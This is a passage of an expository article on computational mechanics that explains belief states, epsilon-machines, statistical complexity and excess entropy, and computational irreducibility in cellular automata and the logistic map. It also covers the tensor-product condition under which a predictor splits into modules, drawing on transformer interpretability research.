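# When a process has a compact, modular predictive model and when it is computationally irreducible

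## What is to be predicted, and what compact, modular and irreducible mean

A predictive model takes what a process has done so far and returns probabilities for what it will do next. Some processes allow a model that is small and made of separate parts. A tide table, for example, adds up a few dozen regular oscillations. Each follows some motion of the sun or the moon and can be calculated without knowing the state of the others. For other processes, there seems to be no quicker way to find out what happens than to run them.

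Three bodies of theory help to tell these cases apart. Computational mechanics, which developed from physics and information theory, constructs the smallest predictor that loses no information about a process's future. Coarse-graining and renormalization, which come from statistical physics, produce descriptions that deliberately leave out detail. The theory of computational irreducibility concerns processes that cannot be forecast faster than they unfold. The question also matters in practice, because engineers now train neural networks with billions of parameters to predict text, and whether such a network can be taken apart into understandable pieces depends partly on whether the process it learned to predict has pieces. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) ask how and why a transformer, the usual architecture of language models,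 would come to represent a world of parts when it receives only an undifferentiated stream of tokens.

### Processes, hidden states and beliefs

A process is a source that produces a sequence of observations over time, either by a fixed rule or with some randomness. *Agentic Information Theory* (Crutchfield and Jurgens, 2025) defines it formally as a sequence of random variables, one for each time step, that all take values from the same finite alphabet, together with a probability for every finite string of values. A predictor is anything that turns past observations into probabilities for future ones, such as a formula, a trained network or a person.

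Observations often come from a process whose states are hidden. A hidden Markov model describes such a process as a generator that, at each step, emits a symbol and moves at random to a next state, with probabilities that depend only on its present state. Shai and colleagues point out that a slightly generalized version can represent any probability distribution over sequences, though the representation is not guaranteed to be small.

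Suppose a dealer has two coins, one fair and one that lands heads nine times in ten. He tosses one of them, tells the players only whether it landed heads or tails, and swaps coins with probability 0.1 before the next toss. A player with no idea which coin is in use gives each a probability of 0.5, so expects heads with probability 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.70.

When heads comes up, the player applies Bayes' rule, multiplying each coin's probability by its chance of landing heads. This gives 0.25 for the fair coin and 0.45 for the loaded one. Dividing by their sum, 0.70, turns these into probabilities of 0.357 and 0.643. The dealer may have swapped coins since then, so the fair coin's probability for the next toss is 0.9 × 0.357 + 0.1 × 0.643 = 0.386, and the loaded coin's is 0.614. These two probabilities are the player's belief state, the probabilities that an ideal observer assigns to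 the hidden states after seeing the past. They imply a 74.6 percent chance of heads on the next toss.

The same step works for any hidden Markov model. For each symbol x, the table T(x) gives the probability of emitting x while moving from one state to another. We multiply the belief state, written as a row of numbers, by T(x), then divide the result by its sum so that the entries again add up to one. In the dealer's case, T(heads) has the rows (0.45, 0.05) and (0.09, 0.81). Multiplying the row (0.5, 0.5) by this table gives (0.27, 0.43), and dividing by 0.70 gives the two numbers above.

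Belief states hold information from earlier observations as well as the latest one. After two heads in a row, the player's forecast for heads is 77.7 percent, but after tails and then heads it is 65.3 percent. Someone who looked at only the last toss would forecast 74.6 percent both times. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) uses predictors of this kind as a baseline for language models.

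The entropy rate is the randomness per step, in bits, that remains even for the best possible predictor with access to the whole past. It is the limit, as n grows, of the entropy of a block of n symbols divided by n. A fair coin has an entropy rate of 1 bit per toss. For a coin that lands heads 70 percent of the time, *Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed* gives about 0.8813 bits. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, showed that the entropy rate is also the best average rate at which anyone can compress the output, a result restated in *How much randomness in a quantum process can be explained using memory?* (2026). A million tosses of the 70 percent coin can be compressed to about 881,000 bits and, on average, no further.

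### Cellular automata and their rule numbers

A process can be hard to predict even when it involves no chance. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells, all updated at once by the same local rule, with no randomness after the start. The simplest kind, called elementary, is a single row of cells, each holding 0 or 1, where a cell's next value depends on its own present value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible patterns, and a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. A rule's number is the eight new values of the middle cell, listed in order for the patterns from 111 down to 000 and read as a binary number.

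| Present pattern | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 | Binary number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New middle cell, Rule 90 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 64 + 16 + 8 + 2 = 90 |
| New middle cell, Rule 110 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 64 + 32 + 8 + 4 + 2 = 110 |

Under Rule 90, a cell becomes 1 exactly when its two neighbours differ. A single 1 on a row of 0s produces the successive rows 101, 10001, 1010101 and 100000001, each two cells wider. Cook (2009), in *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation*, describes Rule 110 just as briefly: a 0 becomes 1 if the cell to its right is 1, and a 1 becomes 0 if both its neighbours are 1. The same starting row then produces 11, 111, 1101, 11111 and 110001, and the pattern spreads only to the left.

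An automaton becomes a process in the sense above once we choose what to record at each step, such as the whole row or a single cell. The two rules' tables differ in only three of their eight entries, but one rule is far easier to predict than the other.

### Three properties that come apart

People call a process complex when its best predictor needs a lot of memory, when that memory can't be split into parts, or when no one can compute a later state without first computing the ones before it, but these are three separate properties.

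A predictor is compact if it needs to store little information about the past. Computational mechanics measures how much the best predictor must store by grouping pasts into causal states. Two pasts belong to the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for the future. The average number of bits needed to store the current causal state is called the statistical complexity.

Modularity describes how a predictor's memory is organized. A module is a part of the predictor whose state can be updated from the observations without knowing the states of the other parts. For example, the players at the dealer's table might follow two dealers at once and keep a separate page of notes for each. As long as the dealers act independently and the players hear both results, they can update each page without looking at the other.

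A shortcut is a method that finds a later state of a process in far fewer successive steps than the process itself takes. A process is computationally irreducible, for a stated prediction task, when no shortcut exists. In *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics* (1985), the physicist Stephen Wolfram argued that a shortcut requires more sophisticated computations than the system itself performs. But some physical systems can act as general-purpose computers, and no machine anyone could build can perform more sophisticated computations than they can. For such systems, he concluded, "No general predictive procedure is possible", and the way to learn the outcome is to simulate the system or watch it.

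A fair coin is simple by all of these measures, but its tosses are unpredictable. All pasts give the same forecast, so there is one causal state, the statistical complexity is zero, and there is no memory to divide. The forecast for the millionth toss is the same as for the next one and is available immediately. Yet the entropy rate is 1 bit per toss, the maximum for two outcomes. A compact model can therefore predict as well as the process permits and still predict poorly.

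Shai and colleagues built a process that has memory and splits into independent parts by running five machines side by side. Three of the machines have three hidden states each and emit one of three symbols; the other two, from the generalized family, emit one of four. At each step the five symbols merge into one of 432 tokens, and nothing in the token shows that it has components. A joint representation, which tracks every combination of the machines' states, varies in 242 dimensions, compared with 10 for a factored representation that tracks each machine separately. The process can also be predicted many steps ahead without computing every step. One unobserved step multiplies a machine's belief state by a three-by-three table, so squaring that table ten times in succession gives the table for 1,024 steps.

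Under Rule 90, changing one cell of the row always changes two cells of the next, so anyone who forecasts the whole row has to store nearly all of it. Slightly less than the full row is enough because, on an endless row, four different rows lead to each successor. The stored information splits into two independent parts. Each new value depends only on the cell's neighbours, so the even-numbered cells at one step determine the odd-numbered cells at the next, and vice versa. The row therefore contains two interleaved patterns that never interact. A formula also gives any cell at any later time directly from the starting row.

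Rule 110 also needs memory on the order of one bit per cell, but each cell's next value depends on its own current value as well as its neighbours', so the even-and-odd division fails. As far as anyone can tell, the shortcut fails too. Neary and Woods (2011), in *The complexity of small universal Turing machines*, class predicting Rule 110 among the hardest problems to speed up by parallel computing.

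A process whose memory splits into independent parts need not have a shortcut, although comparing the two rules might suggest otherwise. Two unconnected rows of Rule 110, recorded together, have a memory that divides cleanly in half, but each half is as hard to forecast as a single row. The only dependence among the three properties is between compactness and irreducibility. If a predictor has a fixed, small number of states or dimensions, repeated squaring always gives a shortcut for computing its probabilities. Irreducibility therefore requires a memory that grows with the size of the problem.

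### Stating the task

Wolfram ended his paper by conceding that simpler computations can still answer some questions about irreducible systems. Whether a process is predictable therefore depends on the question asked, and specifying that question takes five choices.

- The variable. MathWorld's *Rule 30* lists three questions about the middle column of another elementary automaton, for each of which Wolfram offered a $10,000 prize in 2019. Does the column ever start repeating? Do its two colours turn up equally often in the long run? How much computing does it take to find the column's value at a given step? A proof that the colours balance would not give anyone a fast way to compute a particular cell.
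- The horizon. The next row of any elementary automaton takes one table lookup per cell. All the difficulty lies further ahead.
- The error. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025), in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, argue that many real problems need long chains of successive steps, but they allow that an approximate answer, found without the chain, may be accurate enough for practical use.
- The starting conditions. Rule 110 can imitate a general-purpose computer when the row begins with carefully designed repeating patterns to the left and right of the input. Started from all 0s, it stays at all 0s for ever. Hardness results concern the worst case, and Liu and colleagues grant that a fast method may still cover most of the cases that occur.
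- The computing budget, which covers both the total work and the number of steps that have to follow one another.

A properly stated task can still be short. *Nontrivial Turmites are Turing-universal* (2017) studies simple machines that walk over a grid and rewrite the cells they visit. Its prediction problem is to decide, given a finite starting pattern, a cell and a time t, whether the walker reaches that cell before t. The variable to predict is a yes or no, the horizon is t, the answer has to be right, and any finite pattern may be the start. Only the budget remains to be specified.

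Computer scientists classify methods by how fast the number of steps grows with the size of the input. A method runs in polynomial time if its number of steps stays below some fixed power of the input size. When the power is two, doubling the input quadruples the work. An exponential method can double its work with every added symbol, which makes it impractical for inputs of a few hundred symbols. By this standard, plain simulation seems efficient, since running a system for t steps takes t steps' worth of work.

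Whether simulating t steps takes exponential or polynomial time depends on how t is written. Wolfram measures the input by the number of digits in t. A million has only seven digits, so a simulation of a million steps is exponentially longer than its input. Neary and Woods write t as a string of t marks, which makes the input as long as the simulation. Simulation then takes polynomial time, and the remaining question is whether many processors working in parallel could finish much sooner.

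Parallel time counts the successive rounds of work needed when many processors act at once. One person needs 999,999 additions to sum a million numbers, but half a million people can add them in pairs, then add those sums in pairs, and so on, finishing in 20 rounds. A parallel method counts as fast if the number of rounds grows no faster than a power of the logarithm of the input size, and the number of processors grows no faster than a polynomial in that size. Liu and colleagues illustrate the limits of parallel work with Sudoku. Several people can fill in different blanks of an easy puzzle at the same time, but extra people don't help with a hard one, because each blank can be filled in only after another has been solved.

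A problem is P-complete if it can be solved in polynomial time and every other problem solvable in polynomial time can be translated into it with little computation. A fast parallel method for one P-complete problem would give fast parallel methods for all of them, which few computer scientists believe is possible. P-completeness is the usual evidence for irreducibility, but that evidence depends on the assumption that some problems solvable in polynomial time have no fast parallel method.

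### One process, two verdicts

The logistic map shows how much the answer can depend on what is being predicted. It repeatedly replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with x′ = 4x(1−x). Biologists have used maps of this family as crude models of a population that grows when small and starves when large.

If x is written as sin²(πθ), then 4x(1−x) equals sin²(2πθ), so each step of the map doubles θ. In binary, doubling moves every digit one place to the left, and the digit that crosses the point can be dropped because adding a whole number to θ leaves sin²(πθ) unchanged. Each step therefore loses one binary digit of the starting value of θ. Someone who measures that value to 20 bits, or about one part in a million, has an uncertainty of about one part in a thousand after 10 steps and no useful forecast after 20. Making the measurement a thousand times more precise extends the forecast by only about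 ten steps.

Suppose we want to predict x itself at step 30 with an error of at most 0.1, given a typical start known to 20 bits and unlimited computing. This is impossible because we have too little information about the start. *On a generalization of the logistic map* gives a closed formula for step n, xₙ = sin²(2ⁿπθ₀), which skips the intermediate steps, but it needs digits of θ₀ that nobody has. This system is chaotic and has a shortcut, although Wolfram expected many chaotic systems to be computationally irreducible.

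The variable to be predicted could instead be the share of time that x spends below 0.1 over a very long run. For almost every starting value, the successive values of θ spread evenly between 0 and 1, and x is below 0.1 when θ is within arcsin(√0.1)/π of either end. The share is therefore (2/π) arcsin(√0.1), or about 20.5 percent, roughly twice what it would be if x were spread evenly. This calculation takes one line and doesn't require measuring the starting value. Another possible variable is whether x is above or below one half at each step. For a typical starting value, this record is statistically the same as tosses of a fair coin, so its entropy rate is 1 bit per step and a predictive model needs no memory of earlier steps.

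"Almost every start" leaves exceptions. A start at exactly 0.75 stays there forever, so it spends no time below 0.1. If the multiplier is 2.5 instead of 4, the map settles at 0.6 from any start strictly between 0 and 1, so the distant future is easier to forecast than the next step. According to *Invariant density statistical quantifiers and a temperature for the logistic map* (2025), the long-run distribution has no closed formula for most multipliers, so even the statistical question requires numerical work.

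## Building the smallest predictor of a process

We can build a predictor directly from the definition of a causal state. We group the pasts that give the same forecast, and each group becomes a state of the predictor. For each state, we then work out how likely each next symbol is and which state that symbol leads to. The current state and the new symbol determine the next state, because two pasts that give the same forecast for the whole future still do so after the same symbol extends both. The causal states and their transitions make up the epsilon-machine, which James Crutchfield and Karl Young introduced in 1989. According to *The Origins of Computational Mechanics* (2017), the epsilon-machine refined earlier methods for identifying chaotic dynamics in turbulent fluids.

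The golden mean process is a good first example. It produces 0 or 1 with equal probability, except after a 0, when it always produces a 1, so two 0s never occur in a row. (With each added symbol, the number of allowed strings grows by a factor that approaches the golden ratio, about 1.618.) The forecast depends only on the last symbol, so the process has two causal states, one for all pasts that end in 1 and one for all pasts that end in 0.

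At each step in the first state, the process has a 1/2 chance of moving to the second state, where it stays for one step before returning. It therefore spends 2/3 of its time in the first state and 1/3 in the second. The statistical complexity is the entropy of these two probabilities, (2/3) log₂(3/2) + (1/3) log₂ 3, or 0.918 bits. The next symbol has one bit of entropy in the first state and none in the second, so the entropy rate is 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0 = 0.667 bits per symbol.

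### Why no smaller predictor does as well

A predictor of the golden mean process could also store the last two symbols. These are 01, 10 or 11, each with probability 1/3, so the predictor stores log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits. It forecasts as well as possible, but it keeps 01 and 11 as separate states even though they give the same forecast. *Computational Mechanics* (Shalizi and Crutchfield, 1999) proves that every predictor that forecasts equally well is either the epsilon-machine with its states relabeled or a version of it with some states split unnecessarily.

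The proof starts from the fact that a predictor's state is a summary of the past, so it can't contain more information about the future than the past does. The causal states reach this limit by construction. Suppose another predictor also reaches it, although one of its states combines pasts from two different causal states. The forecast from that state is a mixture of two different distributions. A mixture of different distributions has higher entropy than their average entropy, so this predictor leaves more uncertainty about the future than the causal states do, which contradicts the assumption that it reaches the limit.

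Each state of a rival model that predicts equally well therefore lies inside a single causal state, apart from pasts with probability zero. This means the rival's state determines the causal state. A function of a variable can't have more entropy than the variable itself, so the rival must store at least as many bits as the epsilon-machine. If it stores exactly as many, the causal state also determines the rival's state, and the two sets of states are the same.

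The theorem applies to forecasting futures of every length, and a smaller predictor may be enough if only the next symbol matters. It also assumes that an observer can work out the predictor's state from the past, which isn't true of a generator's hidden states.

### Stored and shared information

The even process produces 1s in blocks of even length, separated by 0s. After a 0 or a completed pair of 1s, it emits 0 or 1 with equal probability. After the first 1 of a pair, it always emits the second. Its two causal states correspond to an even or odd number of 1s since the last 0. Its transition diagram is the same as that of the golden mean process, except that the two symbols emitted from the even state are swapped. The two processes therefore have the same state probabilities, statistical complexity and entropy rate.

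An observer who sees only recent symbols needs just the last one to predict the golden mean process. In the even process, any window that includes a 0 reveals the state, but a window of only 1s doesn't, because the observer can't tell whether the number of 1s since the last 0 is odd or even. The last 20 symbols are all 1s about once in every 1,024 steps. An observer with a 20-symbol window then gives 0 a probability of 1/3, when the correct probability is either 1/2 or 0. A table of all possible 20-symbol windows needs 28,656 entries and still gives this wrong probability, while the two-state machine never does. No source with a finite window can generate the even process (Still, Crutchfield and Ellison, *Optimal Causal Inference*, 2007). Longer windows improve prediction, but "with exponentially diminishing returns" (*Spectral Simplicity of Apparent Complexity, Part II*, 2017).

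Excess entropy, the information that the past shares with the future, measures this difference. *The Organization of Intrinsic Computation* (2008) calculates it by finding how much more random the process appears than it really is at each window length, then adding up the results. When no past symbols are known, the next symbol of either process has an entropy of 0.918 bits, which overestimates the randomness by 0.252 bits. In the golden mean process, knowing one past symbol removes the whole overestimate, so the excess entropy is 0.252 bits. In the even process, the overestimates are 0.252, 0.208, 0.126, 0.104 and so on, halving every two symbols, and they add up to 0.918 bits.

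| | Golden mean process | Even process |
|---|---|---|
| State with probability 2/3 | last symbol was 1 | even number of 1s since the last 0 |
| State with probability 1/3 | last symbol was 0 | odd number of 1s since the last 0 |
| Statistical complexity (stored) | 0.918 bits | 0.918 bits |
| Excess entropy (shared) | 0.252 bits | 0.918 bits |
| Stored but not shared | 0.667 bits | 0 |
| Entropy rate | 0.667 bits per symbol | 0.667 bits per symbol |
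| Past needed for a perfect forecast | 1 symbol | no fixed number is always enough |

Shalizi and Crutchfield proved that the shared information cannot exceed the stored information. *Information Accessibility and Cryptic Processes* (2009) calls the difference crypticity, which is the uncertainty about the present causal state that remains even given the entire future. If the future of the golden mean process begins with a 0, the present state must be the first one, because a 0 can't follow a 0. If it begins with a 1, as it does two thirds of the time, the two states are equally likely, and later symbols don't help distinguish them. This leaves one bit of uncertainty two thirds of the time, so the crypticity is 0.667 bits. In the even process, counting the 1s before the next 0 always reveals the present state, so the crypticity is zero.

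A predictor of the golden mean process still needs the extra memory, because its next forecast depends on which state it is in. Someone who estimated the memory only from correlations between past and future would get 0.252 bits, just over a quarter of what a perfect predictor must store.

### When the causal states never run out

Knowing how a process works doesn't guarantee a small predictor. The dealer with two coins has only two hidden states, but a player's belief about them takes infinitely many values as the tosses go on. Each value gives a different chance of heads, so each is a separate causal state. Jurgens and Crutchfield (2021), in *Divergent Predictive States*, treat this as the typical outcome for a hidden Markov model in which the present state and the emitted symbol don't determine the next state. The mathematician David Blackwell encountered it in the 1950s while trying to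 calculate the entropy rates of such processes.

The Mess3 process is a standard example. It has three hidden states, A, B and C, and three symbols with the same names. In one version, the process stays in its current state with probability 0.7 or moves to either of the others with probability 0.15 each. The state it arrives in emits its own symbol with probability 0.6 and each of the other two with probability 0.2. An observer who starts with the three states equally likely and sees an A then assigns probabilities (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) to states A, B and C. A second A changes these to (0.735, 0.133, 0.133), while a B changes them to (0.316, 0.513, 0.171). Seeing B first and then A gives (0.513, 0.316, 0.171), so the order of the symbols matters.

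Each added symbol triples the number of possible histories, and the number of beliefs grows with it. Since different beliefs give different forecasts here, there are infinitely many causal states and the statistical complexity is infinite. *Nearly Maximally Predictive Features and Their Dimensions* (Marzen and Crutchfield, 2017) plots 2,391,484 beliefs for this version, the number of strings of up to 13 symbols. Each belief is a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty about one state. Observing a symbol shrinks the triangle and moves it towards one corner. Repeating these three moves, one for each symbol, in every possible order produces a fractal, a shape that contains smaller, slightly distorted copies of itself. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) recovers the same shape from a trained network.

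Prediction sometimes needs only finite memory even when there are infinitely many beliefs. Jurgens and Crutchfield describe a two-state generator whose beliefs form a Cantor set, the points that remain after repeatedly removing the middle of every interval. Each belief gives the two symbols equal probability, so the output is a series of fair coin flips, and merging beliefs that give the same forecast leaves one causal state. They regard such cases as rare and easy to check for. Mess3 also contains one. If it moves to each of its three states with probability 1/3, whatever its present state, the output is a series of rolls of a three-sided die.

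Fractal dimension can show which generators of this kind are harder to predict, which the number of states can't do if it is infinite for nearly all of them. We cover the triangle with small boxes and count those that contain at least one belief. If the count grows as (1/ε)^d when the box side ε shrinks, then d is the box-counting dimension. For the version of Mess3 above, Marzen and Crutchfield estimated a dimension of about 1.8, so halving the box side multiplies the count by about 3.5, compared with 4 for a filled triangle. When the chance of moving to each of the other states falls from 0.15 to 0.05, the dimension rises to about 1.9.

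A related quantity, the information dimension, also accounts for how often the process visits each box. It is the number of bits of memory added each time the box side is halved. Jurgens and Crutchfield call it the statistical complexity dimension when they apply it to the epsilon-machine. For generators with two hidden states, they calculate it by dividing the entropy rate by the average rate at which updates shrink the distance between beliefs. The entropy rate measures how fast the likely histories multiply, and the shrinkage rate measures how fast the differences between them become negligible. In the Cantor example with s = 3, each step doubles the number of histories and shrinks distances threefold, so the beliefs have dimension log 2 / log 3, or about 0.63. The formula is exact only if different symbols send beliefs to separate regions. If the regions overlap, it gives an upper limit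 that is sometimes well above the true dimension.

Dimension describes the resources a predictor needs for ever finer accuracy, which can be very different from those it needs for useful accuracy. If every state of Mess3 emits the three symbols with equal probability, the observations contain no information about the state and the belief never changes. Jurgens and Crutchfield show that making the probabilities unequal by an arbitrarily small amount produces infinitely many beliefs, with a dimension that can be as high as 2. But those beliefs all lie close together, and a predictor that treated them as one would lose almost no accuracy. They therefore recommend looking at the area the beliefs occupy as well as their dimension.

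We can also measure a predictor's size by counting dimensions instead of bits. An exact belief about Mess3 takes infinitely many bits to store but has only two independent numbers, because the three probabilities add up to one. In *Beliefs in Feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) count the dimensions needed for prediction and show that this number grows much more slowly when beliefs split into separate parts. The fractal dimension is a lower limit on it. By this measure, Mess3 has a compact predictor if the predictor can store real numbers precisely enough.

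### Trading memory for accuracy

Actual predictors have finite memory, which can limit their accuracy. Marzen and Crutchfield measure the loss as the part of the excess entropy that the predictor doesn't capture. They compare two ways to save memory: storing only the last few symbols, and calculating the exact belief but recording only the box that contains it.

With boxes, the number of states needed to reduce the loss to δ grows no faster than about (1/δ)^d, where d is the box-counting dimension. For the Mess3 version with dimension 1.8, reducing the loss tenfold takes at most about 63 times as many states, or about six more bits of memory. With windows, the exponent is the growth rate of the number of possible strings divided by the rate at which longer windows improve the forecast. This exponent can be arbitrarily large if the improvement is slow, whereas the exponent for boxes can't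 exceed the number of hidden states in the generator. These are upper limits for small losses, and one step in deriving them rests on what Marzen and Crutchfield call a plausibility argument. The state count for boxes also excludes the computation needed to find the exact belief before assigning it to a box.

Still and colleagues find the best approximate states by optimization instead of fixing them in advance. A model assigns each past to a state, possibly at random. Its score is the information that the states carry about the future, minus λ times the information they carry about the past, so a larger λ penalizes memory more. When λ is large, the best model has a single state and predicts nothing beyond the average. As λ decreases, the best model gains states, and Still and colleagues proved that its assignment converges to the causal states as λ goes to zero. The result would not follow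 if λ were zero from the start, because predictors that store more about the past than prediction requires would score as well as the epsilon-machine.

How much memory a predictor can save by giving up some predictive information depends on the structure of the process. A repeating 0011 has four causal states and needs two bits of memory to record its place in the cycle. A predictor limited to one bit of memory captures exactly one bit about the future. The best two-state model predicts whether the next two symbols will be equal or different, but not their values. Memory can be reduced with slightly less loss for a process that emits two random bits and then a third, which is 1 exactly when the first two differ. Using pasts of three symbols and futures of two, Still and colleagues found eight causal states for this process. A four-state model used 33 percent of the full memory and kept half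 of the predictive information, but keeping 90 percent of the information took 70 percent of the memory.

These calculations require a lot of computation when the relevant pasts are long, because the number of possible pasts grows exponentially with their length. *Circumventing the Curse of Dimensionality in Prediction* (2014) avoids much of this computation by first finding the exact causal states, then compressing those instead of raw pasts.

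### Inferring the states from data

So far we have assumed that we know the exact probability of every string. If we have only a record of observations, we have to estimate the probabilities, and before that we have to choose what to record. For the logistic map with multiplier 4, we could record whether each value is above or below 0.5, which gives a sequence statistically identical to fair coin flips. Moving the threshold to 0.75 gives the golden mean process instead, with "above" in the role of 0, because a value above 0.75 is always followed by one below it. This change raises the statistical complexity of the record from zero to 0.918 bits, even though the system is the same.

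State-splitting algorithms start by placing all pasts in one state. They estimate how often each symbol follows each short past, and split off any past whose frequencies differ significantly from those of its state. They repeat the test with longer pasts, up to a chosen maximum length, and split states further wherever the same symbol can lead from one state to different successors. In the even process, a 0 comes next half of the time after a 0 but only a quarter of the time after a 1, so the first test separates these pasts. At length two, the past 01 splits off because a 0 never follows it. At length three, 011 rejoins the pasts that end in 0.

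A past of only 1s, however long, doesn't determine which of the two true states the process is in. These pasts appear as extra states, which represent an observer who doesn't yet know where the blocks begin. Still and colleagues had the same problem with their method. Using pasts of three symbols, they found three states for the even process and a complexity of about 1.5 bits instead of 0.918.

The maximum length of the pasts is hard to choose, because the algorithm misses memory if it is too short, and most pasts occur too rarely for reliable estimates if it is too long. A binary process has up to 1,024 pasts of length ten, and a process with an alphabet of 432 tokens has up to 186,624 pasts of length two. The threshold for a significant difference matters just as much. A test with a 5 percent false-positive rate will produce about 50 spurious differences among 1,000 pasts of a process with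 no memory.

Small samples also make the past look more informative than it is, and this overestimate is larger for models with more states. Still and colleagues correct for it by subtracting a penalty for each state. For a sample of 100 symbols, split into pasts of three and futures of two, the penalty is about 0.023 bits, so an additional state is kept only if it adds more than that. With this correction, they selected two states for the golden mean process, with an estimated complexity of 0.938 bits, and three for the even process, including the extra one. The correction assumes that the errors in the estimated probabilities are small, and two short samples from very simple processes are an easy test of it.

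Bayesian structural inference starts with a list of candidate machines and a prior probability for each, usually lower for machines with more states, and updates these probabilities on the data. Because it keeps a probability for every candidate instead of picking one, it shows how uncertain the inference is. But the number of possible machines grows faster than exponentially with the number of states, so researchers have to shorten the list in advance. Marzen and Crutchfield did so by choosing a process whose epsilon-machine they already understood and searching only among machines of that family. If the true machine isn't on the list, the method assigns all the probability to wrong ones.

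When the true machine has infinitely many states, the inferred machine can keep growing as more data comes in. That same experiment was such a case, and the average size of the inferred machine grew with the logarithm of the sample size. For processes like Mess3, Marzen and Crutchfield expect growth up to a power of the sample size, with an exponent that depends on the fractal dimension.

Drift causes a different kind of error. Shalizi and Crutchfield assume that the process is stationary, meaning that its probabilities don't change over time. Suppose a coin lands heads 30 percent of the time in the first half of a record and 70 percent in the second. The tosses are independent, but in the pooled record heads follows heads 58 percent of the time and follows tails only 42 percent of the time, so an algorithm will infer memory that the coin doesn't have. Very long memory is harder to handle,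 because the algorithm can detect only dependence that shows up within the longest pasts it examines. A process may even have infinite excess entropy, which no hidden Markov model with finitely many states can reproduce. Marzen and Crutchfield exclude such processes from their results.

### Memory and computing time

Statistical complexity measures how much a predictor has to store, not how much calculation it has to do. Shalizi and Crutchfield mention Charles Bennett's logical depth, which measures the time that the shortest program for an object takes to produce it, but they build their theory on memory. Memory and calculation requirements can differ greatly. For example, the exact predictor of Mess3 needs infinite memory, although each update takes only a few multiplications.

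A cryptographic random-number generator that starts from a random 128-bit state and then follows a fixed rule has a statistical complexity of at most 128 bits. Its entropy rate is zero, because a long enough stretch of output determines the state and therefore all later output. By the measures of computational mechanics, this process is small and perfectly predictable. But if the generator is well designed, no one knows a practical way to work out the state from the output, and an observer with a real computer can do no better than guess.

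## Testing whether the predictor splits into separate parts

An epsilon-machine lists every causal state separately, so the list doesn't show whether each state is a combination of smaller ones. For example, players who follow two dealers at once could treat each combination of coins as a single state and still forecast as well as possible, but they would keep longer notes than they need.

Suppose the probability is 0.7 that the first dealer is holding his fair coin and 0.4 that the second is holding his. If the two beliefs are independent, we can multiply to get the probability of each combination: 0.28 that both coins are fair, 0.42 that only the first is, 0.12 that only the second is, and 0.18 that neither is. These four products form the tensor product (0.7, 0.3) ⊗ (0.4, 0.6). The direct sum puts the two beliefs side by side, as (0.7, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6). Both lists have four entries here,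 but each additional two-state part doubles the length of the tensor product and adds only two entries to the direct sum.

Specifying four joint probabilities generally takes three numbers, because the four add up to one. Here two numbers, 0.7 and 0.4, are enough because the joint probabilities also satisfy 0.28 × 0.18 = 0.42 × 0.12. If the two products differ, the coins are correlated, and no pair of separate beliefs can reproduce the joint probabilities.

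### The exact condition

Separate notes are enough only if the beliefs stay independent as the tosses come in. Shai and colleagues give a condition that guarantees this. For every token x, the table that updates the joint belief has to be a tensor product of one table per part:

T(x) = T₁(x) ⊗ T₂(x) ⊗ … ⊗ T_N(x)

Each entry of such a table is also a product. For example, when both dealers throw heads, the entry for two fair coins that both stay in use is 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.2025.

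For the proof, let η₁ and η₂ be the two beliefs. Multiplying their product by a product of tables gives the same result as multiplying each belief by its own table and then taking the product, that is, (η₁ ⊗ η₂)(T₁ ⊗ T₂) = η₁T₁ ⊗ η₂T₂. The entries of the result sum to the product of the two parts' sums, so dividing the joint belief by its sum is the same as dividing each part's belief by its own sum.

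With the beliefs above, seeing two heads lowers the probability that the first dealer's coin is fair from 0.7 to 0.552, and the second's from 0.4 to 0.316. The long calculation with the four-by-four table gives a probability of 0.174 that both coins are fair, which equals 0.552 × 0.316. Each page of notes can be updated using only its own table and the token, so each part is a module.

If the belief about part n has dₙ entries, separate beliefs vary in (d₁ − 1) + (d₂ − 1) + … dimensions, while a joint belief can vary in d₁ × d₂ × … − 1. For the five-machine process, this gives 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions for separate beliefs and 3⁵ − 1 = 242 for a joint belief. With ten such machines, separate beliefs would have 20 dimensions and a joint belief 59,048. Shai and colleagues also proved that a linear map converts the joint form to the separate one without losing information, as long as the joint belief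 is a product of the separate beliefs.

The condition allows the parts to influence each other through what the observer sees. For example, the second dealer might swap coins more often when the first throws heads. The players see the first dealer's toss, so they know which table to use for the second, and the two pages stay separate. If the second dealer instead reacted to which coin the first dealer was holding, something the players can't see, the players' beliefs about the two coins would generally become correlated.

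The starting belief also has to be a product. In a chain of dependent parts, the parts' hidden states can be correlated in the long run, so an observer who starts from their long-run joint proportions has a belief that doesn't split. According to Shai and colleagues, repeated updates usually move the belief towards a product.

### When a token may be noise

A small amount of noise in the observations is enough to break the condition. Suppose an observer gives each of two parts a probability of 0.5 of being "on", and some tokens are random replacements. A token arrives that would raise both probabilities to 0.9 if it were genuine and leave them at 0.5 if it were a replacement. The observer judges the two cases equally likely, so the new belief is an even mixture of (0.9, 0.9) and (0.5, 0.5). The probability that both parts are on is (0.81 + 0.25)/2 = 0.53. Each part is on with probability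 0.7, so two separate beliefs would instead give 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49.

The parts are correlated because the observer's doubt about the token affects both. If the observer later learns that the first part is on, the token is more likely to have been genuine, and the probability that the second part is on rises from 0.70 to 0.53/0.70 = 0.76. Keeping a separate probability distribution for each part loses this correlation. Algebraically, the table for a token that may be noise is a weighted sum of tensor products, which is usually not itself a tensor product.

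Shai and colleagues show that the closest belief that ignores the correlation, measured by relative entropy, is the product of each part's own probabilities. The remaining gap is the mutual information between the parts. In this example it is about 0.025 bits, so an observer who replaces the true belief with the product once can lose at most that much over the entire future. The loss can recur with every doubtful token, but if noise is rare, the beliefs stay close to products and tracking each part separately remains a good approximation.

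### A split always exists

The tensor-product condition is restrictive only when the parts are fixed in advance, because we can always meet it if we choose the parts ourselves.

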